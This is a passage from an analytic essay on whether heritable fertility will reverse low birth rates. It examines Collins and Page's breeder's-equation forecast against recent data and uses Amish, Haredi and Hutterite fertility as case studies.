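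*Consistency and Variation in Natural Selection on Personality Across 17 Countries* found the opposite for conscientiousness, with more conscientious people having more children in a sample of 22,636. Very open people had fewer children than everyone else, according to PsyPost's *New study finds conscientiousness linked to higher reproductive success worldwide*, while extraversion was associated with more children in Thailand and fewer in Algeria and Tunisia. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether conscientiousness led people to have more children or raising children made them more conscientious. Briley and colleagues report that studies following people over time consistently find that personality predicts later childbearing, while evidence that children change their parents' personalities is less consistent.

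An association between personality and family size need not have a genetic basis. *Genetic Associations Between Personality Traits and Lifetime Reproductive Success in Humans* tested for one in Finnish twins, looking at extraversion and neuroticism. Extraverted men had more children, and genes contributed to the link. Neuroticism was not associated with family size, genetically or otherwise. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) combined genetic data on between 611,037 and 1.14 million people, depending on the analysis, so researchers should soon be able to check more precisely whether variants linked to each trait are becoming more common.

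Low openness tends to go with conservative values, which also predict larger families. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Conservative social attitudes are linked to higher fertility across 72 countries*, reports on a study in which people with more conservative views, particularly women, tended to have more children. Collins discusses an argument, based on Jokela's results, that religious people have more children because they are conservative and that religion itself gives no advantage. He welcomes the argument mainly because it shows how loosely many researchers define the trait they claim selection favours.

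If selection favoured an inherited attraction to religion, it would raise fertility only as long as religions encouraged marriage and large families. If it favoured a general preference for established customs, that preference could lower fertility once small families became the custom. In either case, people need not want children more for their own sake. The studies of attitudes do not separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, and religion explained very little of the variation in fitness among the Australian twins.

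### Whether small families weaken the capacity to conceive

Some biologists worry about the opposite change. In *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, Aitken (2024) proposes a "post-transition trap", in which low birth rates eventually reduce fecundity. In South Korea, Singapore and similar economies, fertility fell from more than five children per woman to two or fewer in about 20 years. Aitken argues that this was too fast to have altered inherited fecundity, so these populations could still return to large families if they wanted to. He thinks they may lose that ability over many generations.

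His main argument is that small families relax selection. A woman with a 20% chance of conceiving each month waits five months on average, and a woman with a 10% chance waits ten. If both start trying at 25 and want two children, both will probably have them, so variants that halve the monthly chance have little effect on family size. Selection removes such variants more slowly, and new mutations can build up.

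Assisted reproduction, which accounts for more than 5% of births in Denmark and Australia, could add to the problem. In one common procedure, a technician injects a single sperm into an egg, which allows some men with damaged Y chromosomes to have children. Their sons inherit the damage and may need the same treatment.

The inheritance of this damage is well established, but Aitken acknowledges that no data show whether fecundity is changing. Sperm counts have fallen, but they remain within the normal range, and he finds no evidence that the fall has affected fecundity so far. He also points out that later childbearing might favour variants that keep people fertile for longer. If the two women in the example had only twelve months left to conceive, their chances would be 93% and 72%, and selection would again favour the more fecund one.

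In *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, Henneberg and Rühli (2026) claim that populations are already in the trap, though they call the empirical evidence "equivocal". They report that about 5% of couples were infertile or childless before industrialisation, compared with more than 10% now. But definitions of infertility differ between studies, and couples now start trying for children later.

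They also argue that birth control has left little variation for selection to act on, because most women now have one or two children whatever their fecundity. The variance in relative number of children ranged from 0.14 to 0.42 in five rural Polish populations, but was only 0.10 among 31 women teachers in a small Polish town in 1978. Among all Danish women born in 1955 and 1956, however, the variance was 0.36, higher than in four of the five rural populations.

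Henneberg and Rühli argue that these differences now reflect choice, and that birth control has reduced the heritability of fertility to almost zero. The twin and DNA studies contradict the claim about heritability. It is less clear how much of the remaining genetic variation concerns fecundity. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness*, a Swedish twin study, could not distinguish people who chose to have no children from people who could not have them. However, some of the genetic signals for family size involve reproductive biology, so selection on that biology has probably not stopped.

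Beaujouan and Solaz also object that an inherited capacity to conceive seems to play only a minor role in family size, since earlier research had not identified one even in populations without contraception. The strong resemblance between Hutterite parents and children is a possible exception.

Henneberg and Rühli project that genetic infecundity will make 35% of couples childless in the next century and 100% by about 2300. The projection assumes that ten genes are involved, that each mutates once in 100,000 copies, and that a mutation causes harm only in people with two damaged copies. It also assumes that the strength of selection, s, starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per generation. In each generation, the formula raises the rate of childlessness by an amount based on √(μ/s), where μ is the mutation rate.

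In standard population genetics, √(μ/s) is the frequency of the damaged copy when mutation and selection balance. The proportion of people who carry two such copies is its square, μ/s. With the assumed values and full selection, that is one person in 100,000 for each gene, or 0.01% for all ten. If selection then stopped for ten generations, the frequency of each damaged copy would rise from about 0.316% to 0.326%, and the proportion of people affected from 0.0100% to 0.0106%. The projection also runs for 15 generations, although s reaches zero after ten and the formula would then divide by zero.

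Henneberg and Rühli suggest that single mutations often destroy fecundity altogether. If so, small families would not protect them, because a person who cannot conceive has no children whether the usual number is two or eight. Only medical treatment could let such mutations spread. For damage to the Y chromosome, the proportion of men affected in the next generation is

m + f × (the proportion affected now),

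where m is the rate of new mutations and f is the number of sons affected men have compared with other men. Without treatment, f is zero and the proportion stays at m. If treatment gave affected men half as many sons as others, the proportion would settle at 2m. That would double the number of men who need treatment for this condition, but the condition would remain rare if new mutations are rare.

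## Genetic models that predict a fertility rebound

Several researchers have used genetic models to argue that fertility in rich countries will climb back above replacement level, perhaps within this century. Their models start from the fact that large families produce a disproportionate share of the next generation. As long as family size is partly heritable, the models can forecast birth rates without specifying which traits selection favours.

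### Why children come from larger families than adults have

Suppose four women have 0, 1, 2 and 5 children, an average of two. If we ask their eight children how many children their mother had, five answer "five", two answer "two" and one answers "one". The average answer is 30 / 8, or 3.75, because the mother of five is counted five times and the childless woman is not counted at all.

The same calculation works for any population. If a proportion p(n) of women have n children, with mean μ and variance σ², then a proportion n × p(n) / μ of children come from families of size n. The average family size that children report is therefore

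Σ n² p(n) / μ = (σ² + μ²) / μ = μ + σ² / μ.

It exceeds the average for adults by the variance divided by the mean. In the example, the variance is 3.5 and the mean is 2, so the gap is 3.5 / 2 = 1.75.

This gap is the selection differential for family size. If everyone had exactly as many children as their parents, the average would rise by the whole gap in one generation. If only a fraction h² of the parents' difference from the average carries over, the breeder's equation gives

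rise per generation = h² × σ² / μ.

For the Danish women born in 1955 and 1956, the gap is 1.01² / 1.68, or 0.61 children. A heritability of 0.35 then gives a rise of 0.21 children, the same 13% as before.

Ronald Fisher saw in 1930 that heritable fertility could change a population quickly. His evidence, described in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012), was that a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. Fisher took the near-halving from mother to grandmother as a sign of genetic inheritance and estimated the heritability of fertility at 0.4, although a family custom could produce the same pattern. He also calculated that if 3% of a population had twice as many children as the rest, their descendants would make up half the population within five generations.

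Demographers have generally assumed that low fertility is permanent. In *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, Burger and DeLong (2016) questioned this assumption on evolutionary grounds, because genes influence fertility and fertility responds to social and ecological conditions.

### Collins and Page's forecast

The best-known attempt to estimate the size of a fertility rebound is Collins and Page's 2019 paper, *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. They used the United Nations' projection method except for its assumption that fertility fluctuates around a long-term average once a country has completed the demographic transition. They replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation.

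They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when events occur independently at a constant average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so the gap is exactly one child whatever the birth rate. They set heritability at 0.3, the midpoint of the 0.2 to 0.4 range they drew mainly from twin and family studies. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation. The UN method moves in five-year steps, six to a generation, so the rise is 0.05 children per step.

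The 17 steps between 2010–2015 and 2095–2100 add 0.85 children. Europe's total fertility rate started at about 1.6, so it should end at about 2.45. Collins and Page's median projection is 2.46, compared with 1.83 under the UN method. Multiplying the increase per step by 17 therefore explains nearly all of their European result. For North America, they project 2.67 instead of 1.85.

Their forecast for Africa hardly changes, because most African countries had yet to complete the transition. World fertility therefore keeps falling until around 2060, as the economist Robin Hanson notes in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, and then rises to 2.21 children per woman by the end of the century, compared with 1.82 in the UN-based projection. World population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and Europe's is about 800 million instead of 660 million. Collins and Page put the chance that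 world population will stop growing this century at less than 5%.

### How much the forecast depends on its inputs

According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?*, it is unfortunate that Collins and Page assumed a Poisson distribution of family sizes instead of using the real one, though research has found the Poisson to be a good fit. It does not fit the Danish women, whose family sizes had a variance of 1.02. A Poisson distribution with the same mean would have a variance of 1.68, so the gap was 0.61 children instead of the one child that a Poisson distribution would give.

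The Poisson assumption is also hard to reconcile with heritability. If every woman had the same underlying tendency to have children and family sizes differed only by chance, they could follow a Poisson distribution, but there would be no genetic variation in fertility to inherit. Murphy and Wang make this point about a similar model. Inherited differences would make family sizes vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, unless people reduced the role of chance by stopping at the number of children they wanted.

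The heritability of 0.3 looks high too. Estimates from common genetic variants suggest about 0.10–0.22 within one population and period. Comparing family sizes across generations provides a more direct check. Collins and Page's equation, applied to families, implies that people have 0.3 more children for each extra child their parents had. But in the largest set of surveys that Murphy reported, people from four-child families had only 0.31 more children than people from two-child families, or about 0.16 per extra child.

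That slope includes the effects of upbringing as well as genes, so it should usually overestimate heritability. It can still be lower than heritability estimates from twin studies, but the likely reasons, such as non-additive genetic effects, would also slow the response to selection.

The table below repeats the European calculation with other inputs. It is arithmetic, not a forecast. Each figure starts from 1.6 in 2010–2015 and adds the same gain at each of 17 steps, with nothing else changing.

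| Fraction of the gap that carries over | European rate in 2095–2100, gap of 1 child | European rate in 2095–2100, gap of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (Collins and Page's heritability) | 2.45 | 2.12 |
| 0.20 (high parent–child slope) | 2.17 | 1.95 |
| 0.10 (low heritability or low parent–child slope) | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| 0.07 (genetic influences shared between periods) | 1.80 | 1.72 |

Europe's fertility rises comfortably above replacement level with Collins and Page's inputs, barely reaches it with either a slope of 0.20 or the Danish gap, and stays below it in the other cases. The UN-based projection reached 1.83 without genetics because it assumed a partial recovery. With a fraction of 0.10, selection adds about as much to fertility as that assumed recovery.

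Collins (2013) points out in *Fertility is going to go up* that even a small gain in fertility would matter for population size. Populations with fertility rates of 1.4 and 1.5 would both shrink fast, but the second would have 7% more children after one generation and 23% more after three.

### Whether the gains accumulate

In Collins and Page's model, fertility rises by the same amount in every generation, without limit. Murphy and Wang's earlier simulations, which gave a different result, modelled the population of England and Wales woman by woman from 1750 to 2050, using historical rates of birth, death and marriage. Each woman had her own multiplier, between 0 and 2.4 and averaging 1, for her monthly chance of giving birth. In the version with partial inheritance, from 1880 onwards a daughter had a 50% chance of inheriting her mother's multiplier and otherwise received a random one. Daughters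 inherited the tendency to marry in the same way.

By 2050 this population was 2.5 times as large as one without inheritance. Its fertility rate averaged 1.86 from 2000 to 2049, about 40% higher than the 1.32 without inheritance. The correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes was only about 0.13, so a weak resemblance between generations can accompany a large effect on population size.

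In the simulation, fertility fell from an average of 2.27 in 1950–1999 to 1.86 in 2000–2049 even with partial inheritance, because the underlying birth rates dropped faster than selection could raise them.

The effect of selection also became much weaker over time. The average multiplier rose from 1 to 1.26 by the first half of the twentieth century, but only to 1.32 over the next hundred years. In each generation, half of the daughters drew their multipliers from the original distribution, which pulled the average back towards 1. A rough calculation from Murphy and Wang's figures suggests that the average would settle at about 1.35. When every daughter kept her mother's multiplier instead, the average passed 2 and the population grew to about fourteen times the size it reached without inheritance.

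In the breeder's equation, children fall back towards the current average, which includes the gains of earlier generations, rather than towards the original one. This assumption is correct for additive genetic effects in a constant environment, since variants that have spread stay common, but wrong for habits that people pick up from the society around them and for variants that stop affecting family size when circumstances change.

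Collins and Richards also used the breeder's equation, but capped families at ten children. The selection differential is then 1 − μ/10, where μ is the average number of children, or 0.82 when μ is 1.8. With a heritability of 0.2, fertility rises to 1.96 in one generation and 2.12 in the next, just above replacement.

Collins and Richards also modelled a single gene with a high-fertility version, in a population whose fertility has just fallen from 3.6 to 1.8. If 40% of the population has high fertility, the average is back above replacement after one generation. If 1% does, this takes seven generations when one copy of the high-fertility version is enough, and 19 when a person needs two. They conclude that "only the timing of the recovery in fertility is in serious question". That timing varies widely in their results, from 30 years to 570 at thirty years per generation.

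### What has happened since 2015

Fertility in developed countries rose from 1.56 children per woman in 1995–2000 to 1.66 in 2005–2010, and Collins and Richards proposed that this was the start of a broad increase to above replacement. Collins and Page's later model also implies a rise of about 0.01 a year in every country that has completed the demographic transition.

Recorded fertility has fallen rather than risen. The European Union's rate was a little over 1.5 in 2015, so under the model it should have passed 1.6 by 2024. Instead it was 1.34, down from 1.38 a year earlier and the lowest since at least 2001, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU birth rates fall to lowest level since 2001* (2026). Eurostat's *Fertility statistics* (2025) shows that no member state was at replacement level in 2023, and that Bulgaria had the highest rate, at 1.81. Collins and Page's result for North America implies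 a starting rate of about 1.8, and the United States is now at 1.57. Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, Aris reports, while the model predicts a rise of 0.1 over the same length of time.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition, gives an 80% probability that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The UN's projection for 2100 fell from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. That cut is nearly as large as the 1.1 billion people that Collins and Page added. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a lower peak of about nine billion people, around 2056. They found downward long-term trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories, and no clear sign that the decline was levelling off.

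The UN method leaves genetics out, so these projections are not evidence against a rebound. Much of the revision also reflects faster declines in populous developing countries, where the heritability model predicts no early rise. The evidence against the forecast comes from births in countries that completed the transition long ago.

Even there, postponed births may account for some of the fall, just as a slowdown in postponement accounted for much of the rise in the 2000s. Completed family size would be a better test, but it will not be known for women who were 30 in 2024 until about 2040. The older women Geruso and Spears studied show no rebound.

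### Shocks that could hide a genetic push

Collins and Page assume that no new social or technological change will lower fertility, and they say that such changes could delay the predicted recovery. Collins and Richards argue that fertility has not yet recovered because successive shocks have struck different groups at different times.

Birth rates alone can hardly test this explanation, since selection could be raising fertility during any decline if other changes were lowering it by more. In the European Union, fertility has fallen by about 0.2 children per woman since 2015. If selection added 0.09 over the same period, as Collins and Page's figures imply, other changes must have taken away about 0.3. The same decline would have occurred if selection had added only 0.03 and other changes had taken away 0.23.

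Collins suggested independent tests of the predicted rebound. Fertility fell first among wealthier families, so it should recover first among them. Fertility among the descendants of immigrants from high-fertility countries should fall, then recover later than in the native population. The link between income and family size seems to be turning positive in several rich countries, but the change looks too fast for selection to explain. Comparing DNA from people born in different decades would be a better test.

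A rebound also becomes more likely if new shocks stop occurring. Collins's instinct in 2013 was that most of them had "played out in the developed world". He and Page later argued that people in rich countries already have almost complete control over their fertility, that child mortality is close to zero and that women's employment is close to men's. Any further shock would therefore have to be of a new kind. They mentioned robotics and artificial intelligence, new reproductive technologies and very attractive virtual reality as possible sources.

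The decline since then suggests that new kinds of shock are not rare. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider housing costs, economic uncertainty, changing norms and smartphones, and find that none alone can explain the scale of the fall.

Collins and Page hope that people who kept having children through earlier shocks will be less affected by later ones. How likely this is depends on the traits involved. A strong wish for children should withstand new pressures better than carelessness with contraception would. Collins and Page deliberately leave open why fertility is heritable, so their model cannot predict how much of the resistance would carry over from one shock to the next.

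### When heritability and the variants themselves change

The forecast also assumes that heritability stays at 0.3 for the rest of the century. Murphy and Wang note that among Danish women born around 1890, heritability estimates fell from over 0.5 to under 0.1 between cohorts born about ten years apart. With a gap of one child, the higher estimate implies that fertility rises by more than 0.5 children per generation, and the lower one by less than 0.1. Collins and Page acknowledge that heritability can shift like this, and that a new environment could change which traits selection favours.

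Past gains in fertility can also disappear if the environment changes which variants matter. Suppose selection would raise average fertility by 0.1 children per generation in an unchanged environment, for a total of 0.3 after three generations. If the environment keeps changing, so that only half of the accumulated effect remains each generation, the rise is 0.05 after one generation, 0.075 after two and about 0.09 after three. It then levels off without exceeding 0.1, even though selection remains just as strong.

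Collins and Page respond that different genes may affect fertility in different countries but act through the same traits, such as a preference for children. This may answer the objection about differences between places, but for selection to raise fertility within one country, the same variants must still affect it from one generation to the next.

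## The Amish, the Haredim and the Hutterites

A lasting fertility rebound would require some families to keep having many children through repeated social changes. Three religious communities in rich countries, the Amish and the Hutterites of North America and the Haredim of Israel, help show how likely that is. All three have modern medicine and low child mortality, and each has averaged six or more births per woman at some point since 1950. Fertility has stayed close to six among the Amish, declined from a peak of more than seven among the Haredim, and roughly halved among the Hutterites.

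### The Amish

The Amish are Anabaptists, Christians who baptise adults rather than infants. They travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. The researchers compiled the estimate from an Amish almanac, local reports in Amish newspapers, settlement directories and informants. They excluded related groups that drive cars.

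The Young Center says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) implies a doubling time of about 21 years from growth since 2000. Growth since 2017 implies 22 years, and growth in the past year alone implies 28. The one-year figure may be misleading, because the number of congregations rose by 5.5% that year while the estimated population rose by only 2.5%.

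Nearly all the growth comes from within the community. Families have five or more children on average, at least 85% of children join the church as young adults, and very few outsiders convert.

The best recent evidence on Amish births comes from *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025), which compares two sources. One is a large government survey that asks people which language they speak at home, and most speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, a German dialect, are Amish. The other is a set of 71 directories that Amish communities print for their own use, covering 54,731 households. Both give a fertility rate of just over six children per woman. The directories miss perhaps 10% of the Amish, including many of the strictest groups, so they may slightly understate fertility.

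Whether Amish fertility is falling depends on whom we count as Amish. Among all speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, it rose in the late 2000s and then fell until 2020–2021. Among speakers of Germanic languages with no phone at home, a group that is probably stricter, it was higher in 2020–2021 than in the early 2000s. Stone and colleagues conclude that any decline is very modest. Earlier research found that Amish women born in the 1950s had about six children each, so the average seems to have changed little in several decades.

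Stricter groups have more children within marriage. The table shows how many births a woman would have if she were married throughout her reproductive years. Actual families are smaller because women spend some of those years single.

| Group | Births per woman if always married | Signs of birth control |
|---|---|---|
| All American women | 4.1 | Strong |
| Amish women in the directories | 7.1 | Modest |
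| Pennsylvania Dutch speakers | 8.4 | Modest |
| Pennsylvania Dutch speakers on farms without phones | 11.2 | None |

The last column comes from a method that the demographers Ansley Coale and James Trussell devised. Couples who limit their families usually have the children they want and then stop, so their birth rates drop early. The method compares married women's birth rate at each age, r(a), with the rate in populations without deliberate birth control, n(a):

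r(a) = M × n(a) × e^(m·v(a)).

M sets the overall level of fertility. The standard values of v(a) are zero for women in their early twenties and increasingly negative after that, so m measures how strongly couples limit births as they get older. An m of zero means they are not deliberately stopping, while at an m of 1, women in their late thirties have about 35% as many births as they otherwise would. Among the Amish as a whole, m was slightly above zero, which suggests that some couples in less strict groups have begun to limit their families.

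Amish fertility also does not depend on the early, unplanned births that seem to drive much of the selection in other populations. Teenage birth rates are below the American average, and only about 2% of births to Pennsylvania Dutch speakers are to unmarried women, compared with 35% in the survey as a whole.

### The Haredim

Researchers have to infer who is Haredi, and their totals differ. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, used an algorithm that draws on government records of where people live and which schools they attended to estimate the population at 1.31 million in 2025, or 12.9% of Israel's total. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, give the Israel Democracy Institute's count as 1.45 million, or 14.3%, up from 750,000 in 2009. That growth implies a doubling time of about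 17 years. Regev and Miletzky estimate current growth at 3.45% a year, which implies about 20 years.

They also estimate that 13.5% of young Haredim leave the community and 1.5% of other young Israeli Jews join it. About 730,000 Haredim and 2 million other Jews are under 20, so at these rates roughly 100,000 people would leave and 30,000 would join as they grow up. The net loss reduces annual Haredi growth from 3.85% to 3.45%.

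Haredi fertility rose from 4.8 births per woman in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, then fell to 6.2 in 2020 and was still 6.2 in 2023. Cahaner and Malach report a similar fall, from 7.5 in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023. Fertility has changed differently in each of the three main Haredi streams. Hasidic Jews belong to communities led by dynastic rabbis, the Litvak stream puts most emphasis on religious study, and the Sephardi stream consists of families from North Africa and the Middle East.

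| Stream | Births per woman, 1955 | Peak around 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasidic | 4.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Litvak | 3.7 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Sephardi | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 |

Sephardi fertility had already fallen once, to 4.9 in the 1970s, before it rose again. Fertility can change even faster locally. In Elad, a Haredi city with many Sephardi residents, births per woman fell from 8.5 in 2002 to 5.2 in 2023.

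Later marriage probably explains little of the recent decline in Haredi fertility. The share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who are married fell from 46% in 2014 to about 35% in 2024, but Cahaner and Malach find no substantial change over the past decade in the age at which women have their first child. Regev and Miletzky suggest that housing costs, more demanding jobs for women and cuts in child allowances may all have contributed. Fertility among other Jewish women rose slightly, from 2.0 around 2000 to 2.3, which suggests that these pressures mainly affected large families.

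#### Work and state support

Haredi men traditionally devote themselves to religious study, and many continue after they marry. In 2025, 54% of Haredi men aged 25 to 66 had jobs, compared with 87% of other Jewish men. The Haredi rate was up from about a third in 2002 but has hardly changed in the past decade, and Regev and Miletzky find a slight decline since 2023. Among Haredi women, 81% are employed, close to the rate for other Jewish women.

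Men who study full-time depend on their wives' earnings and on public money. The number of students in religious academies grew by 83% between 2013 and 2023, to 169,366, and Cahaner and Malach attribute this growth mainly to increased state support. A third of Haredi families are poor, compared with 14% of other Jewish families. On average, Haredi households pay a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households.

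This arrangement becomes harder to sustain as the Haredi share of the population grows. Tercatin reports in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* that the Israel Democracy Institute calculates Israel's economic output could be 10% lower by 2050 if Haredim do not integrate. Less public support might push more men into work and make large families harder to afford. High fertility would not necessarily end, but current Haredi birth rates in Israel do not show how many children Haredim would have without that support.

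#### How large the community may become

Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics projects that Haredim will make up 16% of the population in 2030, 24.4% in 2050 and 32% in 2065. Regev and Miletzky consider the 2065 figure far too high. They project 23% if fertility stays at 6.2 and people continue to leave and join at current rates, and 18% if fertility averages 5.0.

The bureau expects 6.4 million Haredim in 2065, compared with 5.1 million in Regev and Miletzky's highest scenario. In proportional terms, nearly half of that gap comes from different starting populations and the rest from different growth rates. The forecasts differ more on the Haredi share of the population, because Regev and Miletzky also expect more Arabs and non-Haredi Jews than the bureau does. Their institute openly objects to using demographic data to portray Haredim as a threat, but its calculations have the advantage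 of accounting for people who leave. All of Regev and Miletzky's scenarios assume higher fertility than the Taub Center's forecast of 4.3 children per woman.

In the 1970s, Arab women in Israel had more children than Haredi women. Arab fertility peaked at 6.2 births per woman in 1973 and has since fallen to 2.6. Extrapolating from birth rates at the time would have led to the wrong prediction about which group would have more children today.

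### The Hutterites

The Hutterites are also Anabaptists, but they own property in common and live in farming colonies of roughly 75 to 150 people. They settled in South Dakota in the 1870s and later spread across the prairies. They followed their rule against birth control unusually strictly until the second half of the twentieth century. They also kept detailed family records, which preachers checked. As *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* explains, these records made them the standard example of natural fertility, meaning childbearing without deliberate limits.

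Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer found that Hutterite women around 1950 had more than ten live births on average. Laing (1980), in *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate*, compared their results with the 1971 Canadian census and found that the birth rate had already fallen in Alberta, from 45.9 to 38.4 per thousand people. Natural increase, which is births minus deaths, had fallen from 41.5 to 35.5 per thousand. A population with no migration doubles in 17 years at the earlier rate of increase and in 20 years at the later one.

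Fertility then fell much faster. By 1990, Hutterite women were having 4.8 births on average, according to a 2010 book by Rod Janzen and Max Stanton cited in Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. More recent national estimates are lacking, but Steven Nolt, the Young Center's director, says Hutterite families are now smaller than Amish families.

There were about 21,500 Hutterites in 1974. If their population had kept doubling every 17 years, it would have reached about 165,000 by 2024. Using a directory that the Hutterites publish, the Young Center counted 58,392 people in 544 colonies. The number of colonies had grown by only 12.6% since 2009, and at that rate it would take 87 years to double.

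#### Why Hutterite fertility fell

Later marriage is the easiest cause to measure. Laing found that women's average age at marriage rose from 22.0 to 24.9 between 1950 and 1971, while the share of women over 30 who had never married rose from 5.4% to 14.8%. But ten births between age 22 and the early forties is about one every two years, so marrying three years later would mean only one or two fewer children per couple, and the average fell by more than five.

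Most of the decline happened within marriage. *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population* (Sato et al., 1994) used a church book of the Dariusleut, one of the three main Hutterite groups, to trace women born between 1901 and 1965. Married women's birth rates rose until the cohort born in 1926–1930 and then fell, mainly because women had fewer children after 30. Total family size began to fall with women born in 1931–1935, who turned 30 in the early 1960s. The paper does not identify the cause. Couples who use birth control to stop after a certain number of children would produce this pattern, but so could couples who had less sex or breastfed for longer.

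The economics of the colonies may have given couples a reason to stop having children. A colony divides when it reaches 125 to 150 people, which happens about every 16 years according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. About half the members then move to new land, where they need houses, barns and equipment. Hutterite families each have less than half as much land as a typical family farm on the prairies. Alberta also restricted Hutterite land purchases from 1942, and for a time new colonies had to be at least 60 km from existing ones, according to the University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren*. Nolt adds that colonies follow a fairly standard building plan, so a family can't add a room when another child arrives.

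These pressures are plausible, but nobody has shown how much each one mattered. The Amish also need affordable farmland, yet their fertility has not fallen in the same way. One difference is that Amish families can more easily change how they make a living. Only a little over a third of the people in Stone and colleagues' Amish samples live on farms. Families look for non-farm work or start new settlements, of which there were 43 in the past year.

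Biology could explain only a small part of the decline. The three Hutterite groups have married only within themselves since 1879, as *Hutterite Families* notes, so husbands and wives often share ancestors. *Inbreeding effects on fertility in humans* found that the most inbred women took longer to conceive. Those born after 1920 still had families as large as other women's, apparently because they went on having children for longer. Harmful variants can persist under these conditions, but they cannot halve a population's fertility in thirty years.

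The Hutterites are the most important counterexample to the idea that high-fertility groups will keep their high fertility. Like the Amish and the Haredim, they had a strong religion and a separate way of life, and very few of them left. Into the 1970s, about 98% of those born in the colonies stayed, so their fertility began to fall while retention was still higher than it is among the Amish today.

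### What would stop the Amish from filling America

A popular extrapolation starts with 400,000 Amish and doubles them every 20 years until they number 330 million, roughly the population of the United States:

400,000 × 2^(t/20) = 330,000,000.

The population has to grow 825-fold, which takes log₂(825), or 9.69, doublings. At 20 years per doubling, that is about 194 years. The answer is very sensitive to the doubling time. At the average pace since 2017 it would take about 216 years, and at the pace of the past year about 273. If the Amish grew as slowly as the number of Hutterite colonies has since 2009, it would take nearly 850 years.

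The assumption of constant fertility would probably fail first. It requires women to average about six children for seven generations, but Hutterite fertility halved within about thirty years. Amish fertility could also fall without a dramatic break with tradition. If the less strict groups gradually adopted birth control, the average would decline even if the strictest never changed.

The Amish way of life also depends on other people. Stone and colleagues note that the Amish use modern health care and take part in the wider economy, but generally do not go to college. This works while they are only about one in 800 Americans. After seven doublings there would be about 51 million Amish, and they would need far more doctors and engineers than their neighbours could easily supply. Training their own would mean longer schooling and more contact with outsiders, which might lower both fertility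 and retention. The Haredim already face disputes over work, taxes and military service, although they are only about 13% of Israel's population.

Land would also run short, but probably not first. Most Amish people no longer live on farms, and the population has kept growing, so a shortage of farmland would be more likely to change how they live than to stop their growth directly.

The Amish could still become much more numerous. Three doublings would bring them to over three million, possibly while most Americans who are young now are still alive. That projection assumes only that the next two or three generations will behave like the present one. Projecting an Amish majority assumes that the community will keep its customs unchanged throughout its growth from a small minority.

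### Whether the growth is genetic or cultural

The speed of change shows that culture largely determines the level of fertility in these communities. Births per woman in the Litvak stream doubled between 1955 and 2000, a gain of 3.7 children in about one and a half generations. Selection adds 0.3 children per generation in Collins and Page's model, which probably overestimates its effect. Changes in who belonged to the stream may account for part of the rise, but Hutterite fertility fell just as fast.

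Differences between families within a community could still be partly genetic. The correlation between parents' and children's family sizes was much higher among the Hutterites than in most populations without birth control. For Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, Murphy reports that the number of children had a correlation of only 0.09 with the size of the wife's family of origin and 0.07 with the husband's. If additive genes alone caused the correlation of 0.09, the heritability of family size would be about 0.18. These figures come from a time when couples did not limit births, and they do not show which genes would matter if more Amish began to use birth control.

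Comparing the DNA of Amish people with that of other Americans would not settle the question. The Amish and Hutterites descend from small numbers of founders and have taken in few converts, so variants that happened to be common among the founders are still common today, whether or not they affect fertility. Suppose 10% of an isolated community carry a harmless variant, compared with 1% of everyone else. If the community grows from 0.1% of the population to 10% because its religion favours large families, the national share of carriers will rise from about 1% to 1.9%.

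The Haredim are less isolated. The community is expected to gain 30,000 newcomers, equal to about 5% of the 635,000 young Haredim expected to stay. An inflow of that size in every generation would steadily reduce genetic differences between Haredim and other Jews.

### Leaving as selection on temperament

Another hypothesis is that departures change the community. If restless or independent-minded people are more likely to leave, and these traits are partly heritable, those who remain will gradually become more suited to its way of life. The community could then grow more resistant to outside influences without anyone intending it.

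The breeder's equation gives an idea of how fast this could happen. Suppose everyone has some level of commitment to the community, the levels follow a bell curve, and the least committed 15% leave. The average among those who stay is then 0.27 standard deviations higher than among everyone born there. For a trait whose correlation with commitment is ρ, the response per generation is

R = h² × ρ × 0.27.

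If heritability is 0.4 and ρ is 0.3, the trait shifts by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or 0.23 over seven generations. The measured education score has fallen at a similar rate in Iceland. When only 2% leave, as among the Hutterites until the 1970s, the factor of 0.27 drops to 0.05 and the shift drops to about 0.006 standard deviations per generation, which is negligible.

The values of ρ and h² in this example are invented. The retention figures for these communities show how many people leave, but not how their temperaments differed beforehand from those of people who stayed. People may also leave because of family conflict, a job or a marriage. The Young Center excludes groups that drive cars, so it stops counting an Amish person who joins one, even though the new church may have similar beliefs.

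Even if departures select for people who like to conform, they will not necessarily keep fertility high, because conformists will have smaller families once the community expects it. Nearly everyone born a Hutterite stayed while family size was falling, so loyalty to the community did not keep its birth rate high. Departures would raise fertility genetically only if the people who left also had a weaker inherited inclination to have children.

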